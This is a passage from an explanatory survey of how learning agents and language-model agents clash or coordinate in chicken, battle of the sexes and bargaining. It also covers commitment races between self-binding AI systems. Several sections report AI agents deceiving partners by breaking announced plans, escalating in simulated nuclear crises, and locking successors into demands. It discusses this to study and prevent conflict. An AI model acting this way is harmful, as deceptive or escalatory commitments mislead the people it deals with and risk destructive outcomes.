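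M-FOS and Shaper also did worse than any other entrant against copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because both had trained only against naive learners. The results for DUOS, which trained with other DUOS agents, support this explanation. Pairs of DUOS agents, including pairs from separate training runs, averaged 2.92 out of a possible 3. But DUOS also crashed in most rounds against M-FOS and Shaper, so its training didn't prepare it for unfamiliar opponents.

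Lee and colleagues scored the chicken tournament first without Shaper and then with it. Adding Shaper reduced M-FOS's average score from 1.60 to 1.34 and DUOS's from 1.81 to 1.52. The naive learner's average fell by only 0.11, and it rose from fourth place to second. We would expect this if leading yields lower scores as leaders become more common.

In a version of the tournament without Shaper, Lee and colleagues compared the original DUOS rule with one trained on chicken itself. The chicken-trained rule gave way to M-FOS instead of crashing as the original did, which raised its payoff in that pairing from 0.11 to 0.98 and its tournament average from 1.81 to 2.11. Yet it finished third of six, while the original had finished first, because giving way also raised M-FOS's average from 1.60 to 2.31. A designer should therefore prefer the chicken-trained rule for its higher payoff, unless the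 only goal is to finish first.

As with Bullies, whether shapers clash depends on the game. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag, and M-FOS and Shaper averaged 3.97 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, they got 1.42 and 1.35, not much more than the 1 for mutual defection. Against the naive learner, however, M-FOS earned 3.88 in that game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper's success also depends heavily on changing its behaviour over the series. In the last match, the naive learner cooperated with DUOS in 93% of rounds, while DUOS mostly defected and earned 4.39 a round. Lee and colleagues then replayed the series with DUOS using its final behaviour from the start. In the last match of the replay, the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds and DUOS earned 1.37 a round. A rival that copied only DUOS's final behaviour would therefore gain very little.

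### Shapers in larger groups

In games with more than two players, several shapers can influence the same followers. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) put Shaper agents and naive learners into groups of three to five, varied the number of Shapers, and measured the group's total payoff.

The best number depended on how many players had to cooperate:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives each of the others 2. The total was highest when about a third of the group were Shapers. When they were in the majority, it fell because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily.
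- **Snowdrift game:** Everyone benefits if at least one player clears the snow, and those who shovel share the cost. More Shapers meant a higher total, because they could coordinate on which naive learner would do the work.
- **Stag hunt and tragedy of the commons:** Cooperation pays only if enough players join in, usually a majority. Adding Shapers generally didn't help, although in a group of three, two Shapers managed to coordinate, with one cooperating and the other defecting.

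In such small groups, a third is only one or two players, so the figure for the prisoner's dilemma is rough. That figure also describes what is best for the group, while the threshold share of leaders is about when leading is better for the individual.

These groups don't show what happens when leaders that weren't trained together meet. Souly and colleagues trained the Shapers in each group together. They tested many groups against the same naive learners, then built the next generation from the most successful groups, never mixing Shapers from different groups. The Shapers could therefore adapt to each other throughout training. M-FOS and Shaper couldn't do this before they met in the 2026 tournament.

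Even a lone Shaper had less influence in a larger group. It exploited the naive learners in every three-player game, but had mixed success with four or five players. It had particular trouble in games that required most players to cooperate, perhaps because one player's behaviour has less effect on what each other player learns.

### Language models trained as shapers

Language models can also learn to shape an opponent's learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts the idea behind M-FOS and Shaper to gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Its method, ShapeLLM, replaces Shaper's internal memory with a written record. Before each move, the shaper's prompt includes what happened in the previous round and how often each outcome has occurred in the whole trial. The opponent is a copy of the same model that sees only the previous round.

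Both models learn by reinforcement, which makes moves that led to higher payoffs more likely. The opponent updates after every 20-round match, and the shaper updates only after five matches. Garcia Segura and colleagues then had each trained pair play 100 more matches.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

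In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator scores 4, so the shaper got almost the maximum. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The opponent got 0.10, far below its security level of 1. A follower that had found its best response would get at least that security level, so this result depends on how the opponent learns and may not carry over to better learners.

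In chicken, a player that goes straight while the other swerves gets 3, and the one that swerves gets 1. When two naive learners played each other, which one swerved varied from run to run. Early in training, the shaper began to swerve less and forced its opponent to swerve.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also checked whether the extra information in the shaper's prompt could explain its success. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current match. In chicken, that player's opponent gave way in 80% of runs, which looked like shaping. But when the opponent used different letters for its moves, which made it more likely to go straight at the start, the better-informed player gave way every time. So who yielded between naive learners depended largely on their initial habits. A ShapeLLM agent facing the same opponent still averaged 2.99.

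In all of these experiments, Garcia Segura and colleagues paired a shaper with a naive learner, never with another shaper. Each player loses 5 points in a crash in their version of chicken, so two shapers that had learned to go straight would do much worse than M-FOS and Shaper did against each other. The shapers learned to go straight by training on chicken, so the result is weak evidence of how language models without that training would play.

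## Do language-model agents clash when both insist?

When two language-model agents prefer different outcomes, they sometimes keep each other stuck in a poor one. How often this happens depends on the model, the game and the prompt. In tests from 2026, pairs of agents mostly avoided collisions in chicken, but chose the same option in battle of the sexes only about half the time. These agents were ordinary models working from written instructions, unlike the ShapeLLM agents, which had trained on the games they played.

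Two agents can get stuck for several reasons, each needing a different remedy, and payoffs alone don't show which one applies. An agent may be holding out deliberately because it expects its partner to give way, which would make it a leader. It may have predicted its partner's move wrongly. Or the wording of its prompt may have made it stubborn, for example by telling it to be aggressive.

### GPT-4 in battle of the sexes

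In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old models. The models played 1,224 two-by-two games of ten rounds each, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each round, the model received a prompt with the payoffs and the moves and scores so far, then chose between two options labelled F and J. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time.

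All three models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma and poorly when players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. In battle of the sexes, GPT-4 did well against a player that always chose GPT-4's preferred option. Against GPT-3.5, which often chose its own preferred option, GPT-4 mostly did the same and only occasionally chose GPT-3.5's.

The most revealing partner was a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite, so its choice failed to match the program's every second round. With the payoffs from the first section, insisting against this program earns an average of 1.5 a round, while taking turns earns 2. A Bully would also insist, but that strategy relies on the partner adapting, and this program never does.

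Akata and colleagues tested whether the wording of the prompt explained why GPT-4 didn't take turns. They changed the order and names of the options, and whether the payoffs were in points, dollars or coins, but GPT-4 still didn't take turns. When they changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 preferred the other option, it insisted on that one instead.

GPT-4 could predict the program's moves, so a failure of prediction doesn't explain the result either. It predicted the pattern correctly from round 5 when the researchers asked for the program's next move, and from round 3 when they showed it the same match as an outside observer. The prompt change that worked was asking GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, which led it to take turns from round 6. GPT-4 therefore didn't use its predictions until the prompt made predicting a separate step. This also counts against deliberate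 commitment, because an agent holding out on purpose would have no reason to stop just because it had written down a prediction.

A short addition to the prompt had a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4 normally never cooperated again with a player that had defected once. After the researchers mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round 3. But when they told it that the other player would defect once and cooperate otherwise, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

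### Newer models in the same kinds of game

Later models vary widely in how well they coordinate in battle of the sexes. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports repeated games in several languages between agents with assigned personalities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents chose compatible options from early on and ended close to perfect coordination. GPT-4o agents reached moderate coordination, Mistral Large agents still often chose incompatible options, and Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated.

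Letting the agents talk doesn't always help. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) compared games with and without messages, using prompts in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Results in battle of the sexes varied strongly with both the language and the model. In English and Arabic, Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without messages, especially in single-round games. There were few runs, so the differences between particular languages may not replicate, but the results suggest that wording can matter even when the payoffs stay the same.

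*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested more models, 15 in all, on 1,535 scenarios that put the games into high-stakes stories. All 15 were frontier models. In the chicken scenarios, both agents cooperated in 77% of cases. Some of the remaining cases must have ended with only one agent giving way, so fewer than 23% ended in a crash. In battle of the sexes without communication, the agents chose the same option in only 47% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from two players tossing coins.

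The difference between the games makes sense if the models avoid large losses. In chicken, each agent can avoid a crash by choosing the safe move, and two agents that both choose it do well. In battle of the sexes, neither move is safe, because giving way fails if the other agent gives way too. The 47% therefore doesn't show how many of the failures came from both agents insisting.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies of the same model could coordinate in a single round without communicating, when each knew that the other was a copy. In most types of two-player game, the copies scored above the equilibrium level. But copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored below the equilibrium level in battle of the sexes and in games where players need to choose different actions. A likely reason is that copies tend to reason alike. This helps them match each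 other when they want the same thing, but in chicken it makes them both swerve or both go straight, and in battle of the sexes it can lead each to choose its own favourite.

The largest comparison suggests that newer models rarely make extreme demands. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games over 51,906 trials. In the coordination games, the models' coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%.

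When the models bargained with each other, their average demands mostly fell between 32% and 51% of the total. Two models that each demanded 51% would exceed the total by only 2%. Individual demands vary around those averages, so some pairs will still have clashed, but the averages are far below the demands in the economists' models, where each side tries to take everything.

Affonso also found that models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less when bargaining, even though cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Results for one version also don't carry over to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. GPT-4's stubborn play in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how later OpenAI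 models play.

### Daring models in a mixed population

Whether insisting pays also depends on who else is playing. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament between ten open-weight models, with 300 independent one-round matches per pairing. The table shows the scores of five of them in chicken and in a game where two firms set quantities. Scores run from 0, the lowest possible payoff, to 100, the highest.

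| Model | Chicken | Setting quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 87.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.7 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.9 | 48.9 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 69.6 | 7.8 |

Granite 4.1 8B went straight in 96% of its chicken matches and had the lowest score of the ten models. The smaller and larger Granite models never went straight and had the two highest scores. Going straight was already too common in this group to score well. This result fits the threshold formula but doesn't fully test it, because Mammadli and colleagues used only one mix of models. The matches also lasted only one round, so no partner had time to learn to give way.

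The quantity-setting game rewarded aggression, because a firm that produces a lot benefits when its rivals hold back. The Llama and Qwen models tended to produce a lot, while most Granite and Mistral models held back. Llama 3.3 70B came first in this game but second to last in chicken.

Knowing the opponent helped little in chicken. Mammadli and colleagues tested programs that choose which model to send into each round. A program that knew which model it faced, and picked the best reply from earlier results, scored 88.9, while one without that knowledge scored 87.8. When swerving already earns nearly the maximum, an agent gains little by working out which opponents will give way.

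There is less evidence on populations that change over time. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes earlier experiments that mixed aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and let the successful types spread. Aggressive agents did better with GPT-4o as the underlying model than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So the same mix of instructions can favour different types depending on the model.

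### Warm and dominant negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger tournament, in which 253 participants were invited to write prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Agents could walk away without a deal, and roughly a third of the chair negotiations ended that way.

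The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and for dominance (being assertive and focused on one's own interests). An agent could be both warm and dominant. One very dominant prompt told the agent to open with extreme demands, issue ultimatums and never show weakness.

The table shows the effect the published regressions predict from raising each trait from 0 to 100 while holding the other at 0.

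| Outcome | Warmth | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal on the chair | From 55% to 73% | Stays at 55% |
| Own points, tenancy and job, all negotiations | Up 259 from 1,199 | Up 29 from 1,199 (not significant) |
| Own points, tenancy and job, deals only | Down 61 from 1,804 | Up 41 from 1,804 |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they got slightly less from each one. Dominant agents got about 2% more from the tenancy and job deals they reached. In the chair negotiation, where one side's gain was the other's loss, dominance did not significantly affect the price, even when the agents reached a deal.

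The regressions relate each agent's results to its own warmth and dominance, not its partner's, so they don't show what happens when two dominant agents meet. Dominant agents could have reached more deals with accommodating partners and fewer with each other, and the average effect would still be close to zero. A round-robin average hides clashes between leaders in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues scored every prompt and paired every agent with every other, so sorting the negotiations by both agents' dominance would answer the question.

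The most successful prompt overall instructed its agent to prepare thoroughly, which included working out what the other side was likely to want. That agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still claimed more value than 93% of the other agents. Thinking about the partner seems to have worked better than insisting, though the prompt contained many other instructions.

### When both agents want more of the road

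Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, had two agents divide road space, one acting for self-driving vehicles and the other for human drivers. Both ran on Gemma3-12B, a small open model. Some prompts told the agent to get as much road as possible for its own side, while others told it to consider both sides' needs. The experiment included the case where both agents were aggressive.

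In each round, the agents announced the shares they wanted, and they reached a deal if the shares added up to no more than the whole road. The value of a deal fell by 10% with each round of delay. If five rounds passed without agreement, each side received a share in proportion to its traffic. Failing to agree therefore destroyed about a third of the value of dividing the whole road immediately, which is a much milder loss than a crash in chicken.

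The agents agreed in 750 of 1,080 trials, or 69.4%. They generally agreed more often when at least one had fair-minded instructions than when both had aggressive ones. Since the model was the same throughout, the prompt caused this difference. The agents also agreed less often when the two sides had equal amounts of traffic.

In all 330 failed negotiations, one agent at some point pressed or dismissed the other, and the other responded by raising its demand. This happened in only 2.7% of successful negotiations. Zhou and colleagues point out that the pattern may not have caused the failures. But it does show that these agents, unlike two Bullies, changed their demands.

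*Sharing the Road* (2026) follows one such deadlock between two aggressive agents. One side had 0.7 units of traffic and the other 0.2, so the larger side could expect 78% of the road if talks failed. Both agents kept arguing from their own side's needs. Their demands changed from round to round, but the changes worked against each other, and the total never fell far enough to end the deadlock.

### Threats between simulated nuclear powers

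Agents hardly ever backed down in the most dramatic of these experiments. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, the agents assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then acted simultaneously, and their actions could differ from the intentions they had announced.

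The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of them involved some concession, and no agent chose any of them. The mildest option they used was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. When one side took a nuclear-level step, which could be a threat, the other reduced its aggression only 25% of the time.

Some of this looks deliberate, since the agents reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of Claude's games, 71% of Gemini's and 62% of GPT-5.2's. In one game between two copies of Claude, an agent argued that retreating would teach every rival that pressure works, and then escalated sharply. But nothing bound the agents to their threats, so the threats weren't commitments in Schelling's sense. On average, the agents' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time.

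Bad predictions also played a part. Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000, and Gemini's missed by 149. When the agents underestimated an opponent, they did so by an average of 135 to 179 points, depending on the model. In several games, an opponent assumed that GPT-5.2 would remain restrained, but GPT-5.2 escalated as a deadline approached.

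The scenarios encouraged the agents to stand firm. Some included warnings that a country could lose its allies if it retreated, and in one the rising power was told that "this opportunity may not come again". GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of time pressure and scenario.

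The games between copies have the same problem. Two Claude agents fought to a decisive result in 7 turns and two Gemini agents in 9, while two GPT-5.2 agents went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. But each model played itself only once, and the three games used different scenarios, so these results don't establish a difference in character between the models.

### Telling the causes apart

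An impasse caused by bad prediction can look the same as one between two Bullies. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes repeated games in which agents remembered only the previous round. Two agents that had just failed to coordinate each expected the other to switch, so neither did, and they failed again, though neither was trying to force the other to give way. In other pairs, both agents kept switching between the same two options, and sometimes a random choice brought them together.

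A good way to detect this problem is to ask for predictions separately, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4. An agent that predicts its partner correctly and still insists must have some reason other than a wrong prediction. Another test is to change how the agent decides while keeping the model and the payoffs the same. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) does this with Qwen 3.5-27B in repeated battle of the sexes, where taking turns is one possible equilibrium. It compares three decision procedures and suppresses the model's usual reasoning to see how the model plays without it.

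Poor reasoning about partners may be a common problem in negotiation too. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared four language models with human negotiators and found that the models used a limited range of strategies and that better models didn't negotiate better. They conclude that models need to take more account of the opponent's reasoning, but their measures describe when and how rigidly an agent concedes, not why it refuses to.

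Researchers can test whether an agent insists on purpose by recording its plan before it acts. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded such plans in *When Agents Lie*, which had three frontier models play six repeated games. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, when an agent broke its announcement, its private plan already included the break more than 90% of the time. The same method could show whether an agent that refuses to give way had planned to hold out.

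Shi and colleagues also found that some models treat announcements as binding while others treat them as empty talk. When the two kinds played each other, the resulting payoff gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. An agent that announces it will insist may therefore persuade one partner and have no effect on another. Commitments written in code might reduce this problem.

Private plans are only text that a model generates, and Zhou and colleagues caution that they don't directly reveal how it made its decision. Behaviour gives a stronger test. A deliberate leader should insist against a partner that can adapt and give way to one that can't. Researchers could test the same model and prompt against a follower, a player that never changes and another agent that insists. GPT-4's matches with the turn-taking program cover one of these cases. Affonso's public data cover trials with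 both fixed strategies and other language models, so they may already allow part of this comparison for newer models.

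## Would AI systems able to bind themselves face the same conflict?

AI systems that can bind themselves could clash much as two Bullies do if each commits before it learns what the other has committed to. The argument is mostly theoretical, and the relevant experiments use small learning agents in simple games. Unlike tournament algorithms, AI systems might be able to avoid this conflict by reading each other's code before they act.

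### The commitment race

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control the other, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window, so each agent wants to commit as soon as possible.

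Which agent moves "first" here depends on what each knows about the other when it chooses, and has little to do with timing. Two agents that commit years apart, without knowing about each other, are in the same position as Schelling's letter writers, whose offers bind them before either letter arrives.

An agent that rushes to commit also knows less when it does. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop. The total payoff grows each time they continue, but each player does best by stopping just before the other would. Similarly, agents would do better as a group if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early.

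Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that decide to punish bullies heavily but define bullying differently. One, like the later Godfather, counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other system uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose they are dividing 12 units of computing time, of which the Nash system can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives them 6 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the Nash system 4 and the other 8. If each demands its share under its own standard, the demands are 6 and 8, a total of 14, and each regards the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's story, a disagreement of this kind ends in all-out war.

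Kokotajlo claims only that the stakes justify more work on preventing this outcome, not that it is the likely one. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) also treats commitment races as a concern, and lists three abilities that advanced AI may change: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or building successors, and modelling other agents. But Clifton points out that better ways to commit, such as enforceable contracts, seem to have brought human societies large gains from trade; the danger comes from commitments that are incompatible with each other.

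Two AI systems could face the same conflict without disagreeing about fairness. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) supposes that each system can lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and that each needs some time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has done the same. If each picked a random moment within 100 minutes and verification took five, this would happen about 10% of the time. But a race to commit first pushes both towards the first minute, when even a short verification delay is enough for both to lock in the demand.

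### Agents that disagree about what is fair

The two sides can clash even if neither is greedy. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied agents that all aim for a reasonable outcome but choose it by different standards, in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. The paper calls such a standard a welfare function, a formula that scores how good an outcome is for the players together.

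Their simplest game is a lopsided battle of the sexes, in which two players each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the row player gets 4 and the column player gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0.

| Standard | What it recommends | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Always Bach | 4 / 1 |
| Highest payoff for the worse-off player | Always Stravinsky | 2 / 2 |
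| Highest product | Toss a coin that both can see | 3 / 1.5 |

An agent that maximises the total payoff will never agree on an outcome with one that looks after the worse-off player. This is true even if each agent's standard favours the other player. The row player then insists on Stravinsky, the column player insists on Bach, and both get 0.

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents in this game and three others, then matched agents from different training runs. They used the opponent-shaping method LOLA and a generalised tit-for-tat that learns to maximise a chosen welfare function and punishes departures from it. In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins, agents from different runs generally cooperated, because there was only one obvious way to cooperate. In the two games with several fair-looking outcomes, scores fell slightly when the agents had the same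 standard of fairness and steeply when their standards differed.

The second of these bargaining games also produced punishment. Two agents move around a grid and can collect one kind of coin only by arriving together. Collecting it gives the highest total payoff but benefits one agent more than the other. If the agent that benefits less dislikes inequality, it sometimes takes a different coin for itself. The tit-for-tat agent that maximised the total payoff classified some of these moves as defection and punished them.

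This resembles the clash between two Godfathers with different targets. The agents knew each other's payoffs and had learned in simple environments, so the experiment shows how the failure works, but not how often more capable systems would fail to recognise an honest disagreement.

### How far the tournament results carry over

The two settings differ in several ways that affect how a clash begins and whether it can end.

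| | Fixed leaders in a tournament | AI systems in a commitment race |
|---|---|---|
| What each side observes | The other's moves | Possibly the commitment itself, or evidence from which to predict it |
| Whether a commitment can change | Not for Bully or Godfather | Depends on how the system binds itself and its successors |
| Whether play repeats | Often for thousands of rounds | Perhaps not, if the first clash is destructive |
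| Cost of one failure | One round's payoff | Possibly a war |
| Code and messages | Usually neither | Possibly both |

AI systems able to bind themselves would face the same basic conflict. If two systems each demand 60%, both rely on the other to adapt, as two Bullies do in chicken. A designer who enters an algorithm in a tournament also commits to it before seeing how the rival entries play.

But most tournaments don't involve a race to commit first. A designer gains nothing by submitting Bully a week early, because the other entrants never see it and so can't adapt their designs to it. Committing early helps only if the other side can learn of the commitment while still free to choose its own strategy.

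The analogy is weakest when it comes to repetition. S++ gives way to Bully in chicken only after more than a hundred rounds of poor results, which is a small loss in a match of 50,000 rounds. A system whose first clash is a war can't learn this way, so it has to predict the clash or detect it before acting. Kokotajlo adds that repetition wouldn't necessarily remove the advantage of committing first, since repeated games can also have equilibria that favour one side.

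A large potential loss should also make careful players more cautious. In Clifton's version of chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the one who swerves gets −1. Both get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. Going straight is the better choice only if the other driver is more than 90% likely to swerve. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each goes straight 10% of the time, and they crash once in 100 games on average. If a crash gave each driver −1,000 instead, each would go straight once in 1,000 games, and they would crash once in a million. Each driver's average payoff would rise from −0.1 to −0.001. So large potential losses alone don't make disaster likely. The argument holds only if the agents misjudge each other. For example, two drivers who are each wrongly 95% sure that the other will swerve will both go straight in the original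 version.

Observing the other side can help prevent conflict or encourage it. Clifton notes that a country that monitors a rival closely may detect a doomsday device while the rival is still building it, which makes simultaneous commitments less likely. But a driver has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver is watching. Similarly, Macé and colleagues argue in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that if agents can read each other's code, both aggressive and cooperative commitments become more credible.

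### Would capable agents avoid the race?

One objection is that any system capable of making such commitments would foresee the danger. Kokotajlo replies that agents in a race commit before they have finished thinking, so even a system wiser than its makers may commit while it still misunderstands the situation. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo answers that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might only need to change its code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against. A third objection is that a system that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments and be too foolish to do harm. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. These replies show that the danger is possible, but little about how likely it is.

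A capable agent could make exploitative commitments unprofitable by sometimes rejecting excessive demands. Suppose it considers half the pie fair and faces a demand for 60%. If it accepts slightly less often than five times in six, the demand earns slightly less than 50% on average, so a player who knows the policy has no reason to make that demand. If someone makes it anyway, the two still reach a deal most of the time.

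This policy works only if the other side learns of it before committing. Otherwise, that player may already have bound itself to a demand, wrongly guessing that its partner would always give in. Under this policy, the agent also penalizes honest disagreement, because it refuses about one time in six even if its partner sincerely believes that 60% is fair.

An agent can also ignore the other side by not thinking about it at all. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent system could resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Its writer soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating. Committing without simulating the opponent may protect an agent from pressure, but it can also lead two agents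 to make incompatible demands.

Each system could make its commitment conditional by demanding 60% but promising to back down if it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda argues that a rival that can see this promise will exploit it by demanding more, which gives each system a reason to keep its commitment unconditional.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how this conflict can happen even when programs read each other's code perfectly. Two assistants are scheduling a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

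Suppose each principal can submit one of two programs. A stubborn program always insists on its principal's favourite slot. A flexible program does the same unless its partner's code shows that the partner will always insist, in which case it gives way. This avoids a clash with a stubborn partner, but it also encourages principals to submit stubborn programs. A stubborn program earns 3 against a flexible partner and 0 against a stubborn one. A flexible program earns 1 against a stubborn partner and 0 against another flexible one, because each detects that the other isn't unconditionally stubborn and so insists. Even though the programs can read each other's code, the principals still face battle of the sexes when choosing which program to submit. The stubborn program is the better choice if the partner is more than 25% likely to be flexible. If both principals reason in this way, they submit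 stubborn programs and never meet.

AI systems could also wait to commit until they understand each other. Suppose two systems split a resource equally if neither commits, split it 60/40 in favor of the one that commits if only one does, and get nothing if both do. They avoid the clash if both wait, but a system that is more than 80% sure the other will wait does better by committing. A system that waits therefore takes the follower's role and risks ending up with the smaller share.

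A rule that makes commitments binding only after a delay would let both sides notice that their demands are incompatible and withdraw. But each would still be tempted to hold out until the deadline, hoping the other would withdraw first. The rule helps most if both sides prefer to withdraw once they know about the conflict.

### Three remedies in one example

A game in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) lets us compare the main remedies. Two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army.

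| | Both demand | Only the first demands | Only the second demands | Both refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both armed | −3 / −3 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Neither armed | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

If only one country is armed, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Each representative therefore does better by raising an army, whatever the other does. Once both have armies, the remaining game is much like chicken, with war corresponding to the crash.

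Each country could make a conditional commitment by publishing an instruction to refrain if the other country's instruction is identical, and otherwise to demand. If both publish it, they get 1 each. Such rules work well in the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides expect mutual defection without an agreement. Here, a country that expects its representative to win the desert, for a payoff of 2, has no reason to accept 1. And if its rival has already committed to demanding, publishing this instruction leads to war.

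So this remedy requires instructions that each side can read and trust, and wording they both agree on. Each side must also prefer the agreed outcome to what it expects without an agreement.

The countries could instead tell their representatives to maximise the same welfare function. In this symmetric game, the worse-off player's payoff and the product of the players' gains over the war outcome are both highest when each country gets 1. The total payoff is 2 whether one country gets the desert or both refrain, so maximising it doesn't determine which of these outcomes to choose. In a less symmetric game, the measures may be highest at different outcomes, as they are in Bach and Stravinsky.

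Both sides therefore need to agree on a standard before they release their systems. They also need to know each other's true payoffs, which either side may have reasons to misreport. If the systems keep learning after release, each also has to judge whether the other is still learning to meet the standard. A design called learning tit-for-tat does this with a statistical test and punishes a partner that fails it.

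Stastny and colleagues reduce the need for agents to agree in advance by giving an agent a set of acceptable standards. If it detects that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again from its own set instead of punishing. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. But this flexibility prevents the clash by making an agent easier to lead, since an agent that accepts either standard ends up following a partner that accepts only its own favourite.

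A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one side better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call it a "safe Pareto improvement" if this holds however the representatives would have played, so the countries don't have to predict the outcome or agree on what is fair.

In the example, both countries tell their representatives not to raise an army and to treat mutual demands without armies as worth −3 each, although the true value is 1. The representatives face the same choice as before, with the same payoffs, so they should demand or refrain exactly as they would have with armies. If both demand, the countries get 1 each instead of −3.

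| How the representatives play | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs under the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 / −3 | 1 / 1 |
| First demands, second refrains | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Both refrain | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Each demands a quarter of the time | 0.75 / 0.75 | 1 / 1 |

A country that expects to win the desert can accept this arrangement, because it still gets 2 if it is right. The false value of −3 preserves its bargaining position. If the representatives used the true value, demanding would always be the better choice, so both would demand and the country would get only 1.

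This remedy also has strict requirements. Each country must make its instruction depend on the other giving a matching one, since a country that disarmed alone would get −5. The representatives must follow their instructions, including acting as if the false payoff were real. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is plausible for a system that reasons only from payoffs, but less so for one that reacts to a word such as "war".

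### Cheaper substitutes for conflict

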